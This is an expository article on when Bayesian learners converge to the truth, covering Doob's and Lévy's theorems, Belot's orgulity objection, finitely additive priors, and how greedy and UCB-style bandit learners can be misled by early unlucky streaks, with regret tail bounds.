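Some questions concern the whole infinite sequence, such as whether the share of heads settles at a limit or whether heads eventually stop appearing. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) states the classical result for such questions, which Joseph Doob published in 1953. For every hypothesis H about the sequence that has a well-defined probability, the learner's posterior for H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false, except on a set of sequences to which the learner's prior gives probability zero. Paul Lévy's 1937 theorem covers quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. It shows that the learner's estimate of a quantity with a finite average almost surely converges to the true value.

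The proof uses two facts. The first is that, from the learner's own point of view, its posterior for H is a martingale, since a learner that expected its probability to rise tomorrow would already have raised it. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 almost surely converges, because a gambler could otherwise make money from its swings. The second fact is that for any κ > 0, there is an event C that depends only on the first m tosses, for some m, and agrees with H except with probability at most κ. After m tosses the learner knows whether C happened, so from then on its posterior for H is off by at most 2κ on average. Since κ can be arbitrarily small, the posterior almost surely converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if it is false.

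The failure set for H is the set of sequences on which the posterior does not converge to the truth. This set has probability zero under the learner's prior, but it may not have probability zero under the process that generates the data. If that process is a hypothesis about the coin with positive prior probability, the set has probability zero under it too, because a set with probability zero under a mixture has probability zero under every component with positive weight. If the process does not have positive prior probability, the theorem gives no guarantee about it.

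### From "eventually" to a deadline

Egorov's theorem adds a deadline to almost sure convergence, and its proof shows what the deadline depends on:

1. Choose a degree of accuracy r. Let B(N) be the event that the posterior is off by more than r at some time after toss N.
2. As N grows, these events shrink. A sequence that belongs to all of them lies in the failure set, which has probability zero. The probability of B(N) therefore falls toward zero, and some N brings it below any chosen level.
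3. Take r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and for each one choose an N that makes the probability of B(N) at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on.
4. By the union bound, all the excluded sequences together have a probability of at most δ. Every other sequence meets every deadline.

For the two coins with equal priors, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 95 percent, the true coin's posterior stays at or above 99 percent from toss 450 onward.

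In general, the theorem guarantees only that a deadline exists, and the probability is again the learner's own. Suppose the learner has a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads and asks whether the coin favors heads. Coins within one percentage point of fair have a total prior of 2 percent, and many of them take tens of thousands of tosses or more to classify. A deadline with δ = 0.05 can leave them all out, so it is of no use if the actual coin is one of them.

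### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot thinks these theorems are a liability for Bayesian accounts of rationality, because they imply that a learner must be certain of success on problems where failure is, in one sense, typical. He calls this "orgulity", an old word for pride.

For example, a learner may want to know whether a coin will land heads only finitely many times. It gives a 50 percent prior to the coin being fair forever and 50 percent to the coin being fair up to some toss and landing tails from then on. The prior that the last fair toss is number k halves each time k goes up by one. Under the resulting posteriors, the learner thinks "finitely many heads" more likely than not exactly when the current run of tails contains more tosses than came before it.

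Now suppose heads come up at tosses 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, each just after the run of tails has become long enough to make the learner favor "finitely many". After the head at toss 22, the learner's probability for "finitely many" is less than one in a million. By toss 45 it is back at 57 percent, and the head at toss 46 makes it tiny again. The learner goes back and forth forever, although the true answer is "infinitely many". Belot says that such a sequence "flummoxes" the learner.

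The learner's prior gives such sequences probability zero. With a fair coin, the chance that even one head from toss 20 onward is followed by a run of tails longer than the entire sequence up to that point is less than one in a million. Yet the sequences that flummox this learner are topologically typical. Belot explains this with a game in which two players take turns building an infinite sequence, each adding as many tosses as they like. A set of sequences is topologically typical if the second player can always force the resulting sequence into it. Here the second player can do so by answering every move with a long run of tails and then a head.

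The argument generalizes as follows:

1. For some questions, such as whether heads will stop, every finite record has continuations with either answer.
2. On such a question a learner may reasonably stay open-minded, so that whatever it has seen, some further tosses would bring its probability for "yes" to at least one half and others would bring it below.
3. Every open-minded learner fails on a topologically typical set of sequences.
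4. By the convergence theorems, the learner must give this set probability zero.
5. It can be reasonable to think that nature may be unkind and produce a sequence from the set.
6. Bayesian theory forbids this thought, so it is wrong about what is reasonable.

The fault lies in how sure Bayesians must be that failing on these sequences will not matter. Belot points out that every other method of answering the question has the same weakness, but without requiring this certainty. A learner cannot get rid of the failure set by adjusting its prior. If it is certain the coin is fair, it fails only on the sequences with finitely many heads. Because these sequences can be arranged in a list, it can set aside a little probability for each. It then succeeds on all of them but becomes open-minded, and so fails on a typical set instead.

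Belot considers two responses a Bayesian might give. The first is to dismiss the failure set as skeptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream. But a skeptical scenario would stay hidden from the learner, and in this problem the data eventually rule out every false sequence. The second is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot replies with the example of a physical system that is probably chaotic but possibly periodic, with a very long and complicated period. He sees no reason why finitely many observations should have to settle which it is. He also describes a related problem that affects all priors. Every Bayesian weather forecaster is certain that its predictions will match the frequency of snow in the long run, but each one's predictions fail to match it on a topologically typical sequence of days.

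### Are typical sequences likely ones?

The game that makes failure typical also makes typical the sequences in which the share of heads never settles, although a fair coin produces such sequences with probability zero. The second player can alternate, adding enough heads on one turn to bring their share above 99 percent and enough tails on the next to bring it below 1 percent.

Simon Huttegger's 2015 reply to Belot starts from this difference. In a passage that Zaffora Blando quotes in *Pride and Probability*, Huttegger says that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, that probability is a theory of rational belief, and that there is no reason to expect a general principle linking them in the way Belot needs. Huttegger also proposed a version of the theory that does not distinguish between events that only infinitely many observations could tell apart.

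Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, partly sympathize with this reply but think that many critics have answered the wrong argument. If Belot demanded a positive probability for every typical set, it would be irrational to believe that a coin is fair, since that belief gives probability zero to the typical set of sequences in which the share of heads does not settle at one half. On their reading, he asks only that a learner be *permitted* to give a typical failure set some positive probability. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because a person can want to allow for failure without thinking that typical sequences are likely.

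The philosopher Brian Skyrms answered a similar worry in 1984, in a passage that Zaffora Blando cites. On his view, it makes no sense for Bayesians to ask why they should believe that the real sequence lies outside the failure set, because the probabilities are their own degrees of belief and they already believe this with probability one. That is a fair account of what the prior means, but it does not help someone who chose a prior because it seemed the best available and wants to allow for the possibility that it was a poor choice.

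Brian Weatherson responded in 2015 by replacing the learner's exact probabilities with imprecise beliefs, which in practice means using a set of priors. A failure set with probability zero under one prior can be quite probable under another, so the learner has to decide what to do when its priors disagree.

Zaffora Blando asks how often the two senses of typical conflict. Her results are for learners whose priors give every finite record a positive probability. If a finite number of tosses is sure to settle the question, such a learner reaches the truth on every sequence. If finite data can verify one of the answers, as one white raven verifies that not all ravens are black, success has probability one and is also topologically typical. The same holds for questions that some method can decide in the limit, even if nobody can say when it has done so. The conflict first appears one level higher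 in the mathematical classification of questions, which includes questions like "will heads eventually stop coming up?". At that level and every finite level above it, there are questions on which the learner succeeds only on a topologically untypical set, for any prior that a computer can calculate.

Typical success is not always a sign of good learning, though. The learner that is certain the coin is fair is also certain from the start that heads will never stop appearing, and no run of tails can change that. It is right on a typical set of sequences, but it has learned nothing about the question. The open-minded learner, which responds to long runs of tails, typically fails. This counts against using topological typicality to measure how well a learner does, but it does not answer Belot's complaint about compulsory certainty.

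### Giving up countable additivity

The convergence theorems assume that probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected this as a requirement. Nielsen and Stewart recall his example of a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If the lottery is fair, every ticket has the same probability. The sum is infinite if that probability is positive and zero if it is zero, but it must be 1, so nobody who accepts countable additivity can believe that the lottery is fair. Someone who requires additivity only for finite lists can give each ticket probability zero and still be sure that some ticket will win.

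In 2016 Adam Elga used the same freedom against Belot, constructing a merely finitely additive prior under which a typical failure set has positive probability. Nielsen and Stewart show that uncountably many finitely additive priors give every one of their typical failure sets positive probability. For any ordinary prior, there is also a finitely additive one that agrees with it about all finite records but gives every typical set probability one. So a learner can be as modest as Belot wants if it gives up countable additivity.

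Gong and colleagues reply that this is not modesty. They call a learner's credences, or degrees of belief, deceptive when they converge to certainty in a falsehood. In one of their examples, the hypothesis H is that the share of heads swings forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. The learner gives half its weight to an ordinary prior under which the share settles, and half to a finitely additive probability that assigns probability 1 to every typical set. Its prior for H is 50 percent, but on every sequence except one, its posterior for H drops to zero at some toss and stays there. If H is true, the learner ends up certain that it is false.

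This learner starts by assigning a 50 percent probability to being deceived, as modesty seems to require. Later, nothing distinguishes correct certainty from mistaken certainty ("Certainty is certainty, full stop", as Gong and colleagues put it), and the learner makes the same decisions as it would if it had ruled out deception.

Deceptive sequences exist for ordinary priors too. A learner that is sure the share of heads will settle stays sure even on a sequence where the share never settles. But if the learner's prior is countably additive, it gives such sequences probability zero. Elga's example is more extreme than the one above, since its learner is deceived with probability one about whether the share of heads settles at 0.9. A variant by Jessi Cisewski and colleagues in 2018 leaves the learner's posterior at one half forever, which is less harmful but no more informative. A learner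 that gives every typical set probability one must be certain, before the first toss, that the share of heads will never settle.

The bound η/π is largely unaffected by this dispute, because only finitely many records are possible up to any fixed toss, and so the bound holds up to that toss even for finitely additive priors. In the example of Gong and colleagues, if H is true, the learner's posterior for H will drop to zero with probability one, yet by the bound, the probability that it has done so by any particular toss is zero. Countable additivity rules out this combination.

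Egorov's proof also fails, because it combines infinitely many small excluded sets and relies on the total being small. In 2021 Nielsen published a theorem with two conditions that were supposed to be necessary and sufficient for a finitely additive prior to still guarantee common deadlines. The first is that every event can be approximated as closely as one likes by events settled by finitely many observations. The second is that the chances that a posterior first passes a given level at toss 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to the chance that it ever does.

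In September 2026, *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* refuted this theorem. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In the published proof, the set of excluded sequences can depend on the degree of accuracy, but a common deadline for each accuracy requires a single excluded set that works for all of them. Dividing δ, as in step 3 above, repairs this if countable additivity holds, but without it infinitely many small sets can add up to a large one.

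The paper constructs a prior for which this happens. The prior meets both conditions, and its posteriors converge to the truth almost surely. For each degree of accuracy, the posteriors meet a common deadline on all sequences outside some small set, but no single small set works for every degree. The published proofs of four of Nielsen's other results also fail, two because they relied on this theorem and two because of a separate error. The paper proves two of the four in a different way and leaves the other two wholly or partly open. A small change to the construction gives a prior that is finitely but not countably additive and still has common deadlines. A learner that gives up countable additivity therefore has to check whether its own prior guarantees a deadline, and nobody yet has a complete test for that.

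### Which sequences lead a Bayesian astray

Belot is also concerned that the convergence theorems give the failure set probability zero but reveal little about what is in it. The theory of algorithmic randomness offers an answer for learners whose priors a computer can calculate. Roughly, a sequence is random relative to a prior if it passes every statistical test that a computer program could carry out. Each test checks for patterns to which the prior gives probability zero. The sequence with heads at tosses 1, 4, 10, 22 and 46 fails because a short program can recognize the pattern and the learner's prior gives it no chance of continuing forever.

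Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, consider broad classes of questions and quantities that a computer can approximate. They prove, under a mild side condition, that a learner's estimates converge to the truth for every member of such a class on exactly the random sequences, for a notion of randomness that depends on the class. They conclude that the failure event is not arbitrary, because if the estimates fail to converge to the truth about something in the class, a computable test can expose the sequence as atypical from the learner's point of view.

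The paper also examines whether a program could compute the learner's deadlines. A deadline is a toss after which the learner's estimate stays within a given degree of accuracy. For one class of quantities, there are typically some random sequences on which a program can compute the deadlines for every quantity in the class. For a wider class, there are priors under which every suitably random sequence has some quantity whose deadlines no program can compute. The learner will still reach the truth about that quantity, but it cannot compute how close it is.

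*Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) extends the approach to learners with different priors. It characterizes random sequences by how the learners' forecasts of the next outcome converge.

All these results define randomness relative to a prior, so they explain where a learner fails but give it no reason to trust its prior. If a learner is certain that a coin is fair and the coin lands heads 40 percent of the time, the tosses will almost surely fail the learner's own test for randomness, because the share of heads settles at the wrong value. A program that runs the test could detect this, but the learner's posterior for "the coin is fair" would still be 100 percent.

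## Can an early unlucky streak mislead a learner for good?

A learner that sees ten heads in a row from the 0.4 coin usually recovers, because the tosses keep coming whatever it believes, and later ones gradually outweigh the early ones. But many learners choose what to observe, and they can stop collecting the data that would correct them. A diner who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back, and even years of dinners elsewhere provide no data about that restaurant.

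The Bayesian convergence theorems do not prevent this. They apply to questions that an infinite record of observations would settle, and even an infinite record does not settle how good the restaurant is if it includes only one visit there.

### The bandit problem

The standard model of a learner that chooses its own observations is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Each arm's rewards are random, with a fixed but unknown average. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a doctor who picks a treatment for each new patient and never finds out how another treatment would have worked. The doctor has to balance exploration (trying treatments to learn about them) against exploitation (using the one that looks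 best).

Regret in this setting compares the learner with someone who always chooses the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's average reward and μ(t) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round t, then after T rounds

regret = T × μ* − [ μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T) ].

Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6, the other pays 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise pay 0. The learner tries each arm once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm pays 0 and the worse arm pays 1. A greedy learner, which always picks the arm with the highest average so far, now chooses the worse arm. That arm's average will drift toward 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it includes the first payment. The better arm's average stays at 0, since only another try could change it, so the learner never returns to that arm. Over a million rounds, it earns about 100,000 less than it would have by always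 choosing the better arm.

The learner can also end up with the worse arm if both arms pay 0 at first. If it breaks ties at random, it then stays forever with whichever arm pays first. This adds 9 percentage points to the chance of ending up with the worse arm, bringing it to at least 29 percent.

### Why a larger initial sample is not enough

If a greedy learner first tries each arm ten times, it still has a chance of about 10 percent of never trying the better arm again. The better arm pays 0 all ten times with a probability of only about 1 in 9,500, but a milder unlucky streak can be enough. The learner never returns to the better arm if the worse arm's average always stays above the better arm's average from those ten tries. For example, the better arm pays four times out of ten with probability 11 percent, and the worse arm's average then stays above 0.4 forever in almost half of cases.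 Adding up all the possibilities gives the 10 percent.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) turned this observation into a general theorem. Researchers had believed for decades that greedy learners do badly, but mostly based on examples like the one with a single try. In the paper's model, customers arrive one at a time at an online shop that sells two products, each of which starts with N₀ reviews. Each customer reads all the earlier reviews, buys one product, and leaves a review of 1 or 0. The customers have no reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers, so together they behave like one learner that does not deliberately explore.

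They may interpret the reviews in many different ways. If a product has n reviews, a customer can value it at any number between

average − √(η/n) and average + √(η/n),

and buys the product with the higher value. Here η sets the width of the interval, which contains the product's true average with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η). Customers who use the plain average are greedy, those who use the top of the interval are optimists, and those who use the bottom are pessimists. The model also allows customers who choose partly at random or give recent reviews more weight.

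The theorem assumes that neither product's true average is too close to 0 or 1 and that N₀ is large enough compared with η. If the gap between the two averages is small compared with 1/√N₀, the chance that nobody ever buys the better product is at least a constant times

√((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−O(η)),

where O(η) means at most a constant multiple of η. Wider intervals can make failure much rarer, but the bound does not depend on the number of customers. With a fixed η, there is thus a fixed chance that a million customers all buy the worse product, and so do the next million. The proof combines bad luck for one product with good luck for the other:

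1. Imagine that each product's reviews are written on a tape in advance, and each buyer reveals the next one. The two tapes are independent.
2. Suppose the better product's average over its first N₀ reviews is at most q₁, while the worse product's average never falls below q₂, and q₂ exceeds q₁ by more than 2√(η/N₀).
3. The top of the better product's interval is then below the bottom of the worse product's interval. This remains true because the better product gets no new reviews and the worse product's interval only becomes narrower. No customer buys the better product.
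4. The better product's average has to fall short by roughly √η times its typical error, which has a probability of at least e^(−O(η)). By Ville's inequality, the worse product's average has a positive chance of never falling below a level slightly under its true value. The tapes are independent, so the two probabilities multiply.

For greedy customers, η is zero and the bound is proportional to 1/√N₀. A hundred times as many initial reviews reduce it only tenfold, as long as the gap between the products remains small compared with 1/√N₀. The chance that every initial review of the better product is 0 falls exponentially with N₀, so the one-try example greatly understates the danger. If the gap is larger, the initial reviews usually show which product is better, and the bound also falls exponentially.

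Banihashem and colleagues show that pessimistic customers fail with at least the same order of probability as greedy ones, however pessimistic they are. Pessimism most lowers customers' estimate of the product with fewer reviews, which is the one they most need to learn about.

A small share of optimists is enough to help all customers. Suppose each customer is an optimist with probability q, and the others interpret the reviews in any way the model allows. The optimists keep trying the better product until it has enough reviews for the others to recognize its quality and start choosing it too. For a given pair of products, regret is at most on the order of T × e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q, where Ω(η) means at least a constant multiple of η. With moderate optimism, the first term grows with T, so a small chance of permanent failure remains.

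### When greed works

In some problems, a greedy learner can recover without exploring. Suppose it knows that the two arms' averages add up to 1.1. Once it has tried the worse arm often enough to see that the arm's average is 0.5, it can work out that the other arm's average is 0.6, and it switches.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, find exactly when early bad luck can permanently mislead a greedy learner that has a finite list of possible reward patterns, including the true one. It can happen when the list contains a "decoy", a false pattern that gives a suboptimal arm its true average reward but makes it the best arm. Playing only that arm never gives the learner evidence against the decoy. If a decoy exists and the learner starts by trying each arm once, it has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of choosing the decoy's arm forever.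 If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically, and the problem is so easy that almost any sensible learner succeeds.

A learner can also do without deliberate exploration when the rounds are varied. If patients differ enough and a treatment's effect depends linearly on their characteristics, choosing the treatment that looks best for each patient can produce enough data about all the treatments.

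### Looking further ahead

A Bayesian learner may be greedy too, choosing the arm with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Suppose it initially expects 0.6 from the first arm and 0.5 from the second, and its prior is correct, meaning that the arms' true average rewards are drawn from it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the probability that it never tries the second arm is at least 0.1, the difference between the two expectations.

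To prove this, let Z be the expected advantage of the first arm, given everything seen so far. Z starts at 0.1 and is a martingale, so its average is still 0.1 when the learner first tries the second arm, or at the end if it never does. Z is at most 0 when the learner tries the second arm, and at most 1 otherwise, so the probability that the learner never tries the second arm must be at least 0.1. This is harmless if the second arm is worse. But if the prior gives enough probability to the second arm being much better, the average regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

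An early unlucky streak can mislead learners for good even when they care about more than the current round. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies people who each make several choices in a row before the next person arrives, such as users who prompt an AI system several times to get one good image. Each person has a reason to explore at the start of their own episode, and everyone can see the results. Even so, in the paper's main model, with two uncertain arms and a small cost for every try, there is a positive probability that people give up on the better arm after a limited number of tries. This is true for any fixed episode length, and whether people care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one.

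In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild proved that a seller choosing among a limited set of prices may settle on the wrong one forever, even if the seller takes the whole future into account and values information at exactly what it is worth. The result requires no impatience beyond ordinary discounting, in which each round's reward counts for slightly less than the one before.

For example, a learner may choose between one arm known to pay 1 half the time and another that pays 1 with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, which it initially considers equally likely. As with the two coins, only the lead of failures over successes matters as evidence about the uncertain arm. The best plan is to try that arm until failures lead by a certain number, then switch to the known arm. The known arm provides no information about the other one, so the learner's beliefs never change again and it never switches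 back.

The table shows when the learner should give up. The discount factor is the weight of the next round's reward relative to the current round's.

| Discount factor | Lead of failures at which the learner gives up | Its probability at that point that the uncertain arm is better | Chance that it gives up if the uncertain arm is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 31% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 8% | 9% |
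| 0.999 | 11 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner abandons the better arm for good in 44 percent of the cases where the uncertain arm is better. This behavior still maximizes expected discounted reward. When the learner gives up, it estimates a 31 percent chance that it is leaving the better arm, but more tries would on average lose more reward than the information would gain. A reward 50 rounds away counts for only half a percent of a reward now, so even a loss that continues forever has little effect on the decision. Regret counts every round equally, and by that standard the same behavior is a failure. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the failure rarer, but any factor below 1 leaves some chance of it.

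*Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) studies learners that can vary their actions continuously, as a shop can vary its price. Suppose customers are either very sensitive to price or not very sensitive, and half of them would buy at $10 in either case. The shop then can't learn which case is true from its sales at $10. The paper calls such an action uninformative, and calls a belief critical if the best action for immediate reward under that belief is uninformative. A shop whose belief makes $10 seem the most profitable price will charge $10, learn nothing, and keep the same belief.

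The shop does not have to start with exactly that belief. In 1984 McLennan showed that a critical belief can act as a barrier. The learner starts on one side, the truth is on the other, and the learner never experiments enough to cross, even if it cares about the future. In the newer work, the learner's belief can also be drawn toward a critical belief. Near it, the shop charges almost $10 and each sale provides little information, so the belief moves in steps that shrink as it gets closer. Suppose each observation either halves the distance to the critical belief or increases it by half. One of each leaves three quarters of the original distance, so the belief tends to get closer.

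Suppose that, near the critical belief, the logarithm of the learner's distance from it falls on average with each observation. Then a learner that starts close enough is likely to converge to the critical belief and never find out the truth. If the logarithm rises on average, the probability of this is zero. Loertscher and McLennan prove that such traps exist for learners that ignore the future and, under some smoothness conditions, for learners with a small enough positive discount factor. A very patient learner generally avoids actions that are almost uninformative.

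### How UCB1 returns to an undervalued arm

A learner that wants low regret has to keep giving neglected arms another chance. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, propose a simple rule for this called UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The learner tries each arm once. After t rounds in total, it computes an index for every arm,

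index = average reward of the arm + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has chosen that arm, and then picks the arm with the highest index. An arm can have a high index because it has paid well or because the learner has rarely tried it.

Suppose again that the better arm pays 0 on its first try and the worse arm pays 1. After two rounds the indices are 1.18 and 2.18, so the learner chooses the worse arm, just as a greedy learner would. But the better arm's index rises every round the learner doesn't choose it. Even if the worse arm paid 1 every time, its index would fall to 1.85 after six rounds, while the better arm's would rise to 1.89. The learner therefore returns to the better arm by round seven.

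The logarithm of t grows without limit, so the index of an arm that the learner stops choosing eventually exceeds any fixed level, while the index of an arm it keeps choosing approaches that arm's average. A finite unlucky streak therefore cannot exclude an arm forever, although a very bad one can exclude it for a long time. If the better arm gave a reward of 0 on each of its first 100 tries, the learner would not choose it again until about round 400,000.

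To keep regret low, the learner must return to arms that had early bad luck and also stop wasting rounds on bad arms. The usual proof separates the part that depends on chance from the part that doesn't. The proof is simplest if the learner knows the total number of rounds T and uses ln T in the index instead of ln t. The "clean event" is that, for every arm and every number of tries n up to T, the arm's average is within √(2 ln T / n) of its true mean.

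Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a violation to 2/T⁴ for each arm and each n. It requires n to be fixed in advance, but here the number of tries depends on earlier rewards. Slivkins's textbook solves this with the same device, a tape for each arm. The average of the first n entries on a tape does not depend on when or whether the learner reads them. If there are fewer arms than rounds, the union bound over all arms and all n gives a total failure probability of at most 2/T², which is two in a trillion for a million rounds.

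On the clean event, the rest of the argument is certain:

1. The index of the better arm is never below its true average μ*, because the added term covers any shortfall in its observed average.
2. The index of a worse arm is at most its true average plus 2√(2 ln T / n), since its observed average may be too high by the same amount that the index then adds.
3. The learner chooses the worse arm only if its index is at least as high as the better arm's, and therefore at least μ*. If Δ is the difference between the two true averages, this requires 2√(2 ln T / n) ≥ Δ.
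4. Solving for n shows that the learner stops choosing the worse arm once it has tried it more than 8 ln T / Δ² times.

Bubeck's *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives this argument in one line. On the clean event, the better arm may still look bad for a while, but its index cannot fall below its true value, so the learner leaves it only for arms whose indices are at least as high. Trying those arms further lowers their indices, and the learner returns to the better arm.

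The argument also explains why customers with intervals of fixed width fail. The expected loss from a permanent mistake over T rounds stays small only if the mistake's probability is around 1/T or less. If failure probabilities shrink like e^(−η), then η must grow in proportion to ln T, as it does in UCB1.

### The price of exploration

For arms that give a reward with probability 0.6 and 0.5, the bound allows UCB1 about 11,000 tries of the worse arm in a million rounds, for a total loss of about 1,100 rewards. A greedy learner that starts with one try of each arm loses about 29,000 or more on average, because it loses about 100,000 in at least 29 percent of runs. The greedy learner does better than UCB1 in runs where it happens to settle on the better arm at once. UCB1 gives up some reward by exploring in every run, but this guards against the large losses that occur when a greedy learner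 settles on the worse arm.

Some of that cost is unavoidable. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any learner that does well on all such problems must try the worse arm at least about

ln T / KL(worse, better)

times on average when T is large. The divergence here is 0.0204 per try, which gives about 680 tries in a million rounds and a regret of about 68. The logarithm is the ln(1/δ) from the problem of telling two coins apart, with δ shrinking roughly as 1/T. So the learner can never finish exploring, but it can explore less and less often. Between round one million and round two million, the minimum rises by only about 34 tries.

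UCB1's bound is about 16 times this minimum. Auer and colleagues also describe UCB2, a more complicated rule whose bound can come close to ln T / (2Δ²) tries, or about 690 in this example, plus a constant. That constant becomes very large as the rule approaches this limit.

The minimum grows as the arms become more alike, because telling them apart takes more tries, but each mistake loses less reward. If the arms are too similar to tell apart in T rounds, choosing the wrong one does little harm. For K arms, whatever their averages, UCB1 keeps expected regret below a constant times √(KT ln T), and no learner can guarantee less than a constant times √(KT).

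Simpler ways of exploring tend to have higher regret or require more knowledge. A learner can try every arm equally often at first and then commit to the one that looks best. With the best choice of initial period, this guarantees regret that grows roughly as T^(2/3), because the learner tries obviously bad arms as often as close competitors. A learner that picks an arm at random in a fixed share of rounds never gets stuck, but its regret grows in proportion to T because it keeps exploring at the same rate. If the share of random choices falls as 1/t, regret can be logarithmic, but the guarantee requires the learner to know how far apart the arms' average rewards are. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, this method was almost always the best when well tuned, but it quickly became much worse when it was not.

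Exploration may also burden people who get nothing in return. A patient who receives a treatment that looks worse helps later patients, and customers will not buy a doubtful product just to inform strangers. Slivkins and colleagues mention this as one reason websites and other services sometimes prefer greedy methods despite the risk of getting stuck.

UCB1's regret bound applies to the average over runs, so losses in rare runs can exceed it. The next section examines how large those losses can be. UCB1 also tries every arm at least once, which is safe only if no arm can destroy the learner.

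## Does a good average result protect against rare, very large losses?

Suppose two learners play the same bandit problem for a million rounds, choosing between an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The first learner has a regret of 1,000 in every run. The second usually has a regret of 100, but in one run out of 111 it plays the worse arm in every round and ends with a regret of 100,000. Both have an expected regret of 1,000.

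A bound on expected regret does not distinguish these learners. By Markov's inequality, an expected regret of 1,000 limits the chance of losing 100,000 or more to 1 percent, and the second learner nearly reaches that limit. Most research on bandits has judged learners by expected regret alone. The learners with the lowest expected regret resemble the second one, although their very large losses are much rarer.

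### The lowest possible expected regret

Lai and Robbins showed that a consistent learner must try a worse arm at least about ln T / KL(worse, better) times in expectation over T rounds. A learner is consistent for a family of problems if, on every problem in the family, its expected number of tries of each worse arm grows more slowly than any positive power of T. This condition excludes a learner that always picks the first arm and so has no regret when that arm is best.

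*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) calls a learner optimized if it attains the Lai–Robbins minimum on every problem in the family. Two examples are KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB1, sets the index of an arm tried n times to the highest value z for which n × KL(observed average, z) is at most about ln t. Thompson sampling draws a random guess of each arm's average from its Bayesian posterior and picks the arm with the highest guess.

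### A tail of about 1/x

Fan and Glynn's main theorem describes how often an optimized learner has a large regret. If the reward family meets a condition explained below, the number of tries of the second-best arm in T rounds, N(T), satisfies

ln P(N(T) > x) / ln x → −1 as T → ∞,

uniformly for x between T^γ and (1 − γ)T, for any γ between 0 and 1. The chance of a regret above x is therefore roughly 1/x over this range, so a loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. The theorem fixes only the exponent, so a probability of 1/(x ln x) would also satisfy it. In Fan and Glynn's simulations, the approximation works well over fairly short horizons.

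Half of the theorem follows from Markov's inequality. Expected regret is proportional to ln T, so the probability of a regret above x is at most a constant times (ln T)/x. Optimized learners come surprisingly close to this bound, which is the other half of the theorem. If the exponent of x in this probability were even slightly above −1, expected regret would grow as a power of T and the learner would no longer be consistent.

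The proof uses a change of measure, which means computing the probability of an event in one problem from its probability in another:

1. Let the arms' true averages be μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ higher. Imagine a second problem that differs only in the first arm, whose average is now some z below μ₂.
2. In the imagined problem the first arm is the worse one. An optimized learner tries it about ln T / KL(z, μ₂) times and spends nearly all other rounds on the second arm.
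3. The learner reacts only to the rewards it sees. If the same rewards occur in the true problem, it neglects the first arm there too, although that arm is now the best.
4. The probability of a history in the true problem is its probability in the imagined one times a likelihood ratio. Only rewards from the first arm affect this ratio, and each of them lowers its logarithm by KL(z, μ₁) on average.
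5. After ln T / KL(z, μ₂) such rewards, the ratio is about T^(−KL(z, μ₁)/KL(z, μ₂)). The learner therefore neglects the best arm in the true problem with at least roughly this probability.

The ratio KL(z, μ₁)/KL(z, μ₂) is always above 1, and the proof can use whichever z makes it smallest. Fan and Glynn's condition, "discrimination equivalence", requires that the ratio can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing z. Normal rewards with a known variance meet this condition. If μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0, for example, the ratio is 4 at z = −1, 1.21 at z = −10 and 1.02 at z = −100.

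### Bad luck in the first few tries

A learner could prefer the worse arm for most of T rounds because that arm looks better than it is or because the best arm looks worse than it is. In the first case, the learner keeps trying the worse arm, so its rewards would have to be unusually high over a number of tries proportional to T. The chance of that falls exponentially with T. In the second case, about ln T unlucky rewards are enough, because the learner then stops trying the best arm. The chance of that falls exponentially with ln T, so it is a power of 1/T.

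Fan and Glynn prove that large regret comes from abandoning the best arm after misleadingly poor results. In runs with large regret, the observed averages of the worse arms are close to their true values with probability approaching one. The third-best arm can take over only if both better arms give misleadingly poor results, so the chance that it is tried more than x times falls to about 1/x² for KL-UCB.

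If the better arm, which has success probability 0.6, pays 0 on each of its first n tries, its KL-UCB index at round t is 1 − t^(−1/n). This index reaches 0.5, the other arm's success probability, at round 2ⁿ, so the learner stays away from the better arm until about then. Ten failures in a row have a 1 in 9,500 chance and keep the learner away until about round 1,000. Twenty have a 1 in 91 million chance and keep it away until about round one million. In general, staying away until round x takes about log₂ x failures, each with probability 0.4, so the chance is about x^(−1.32).

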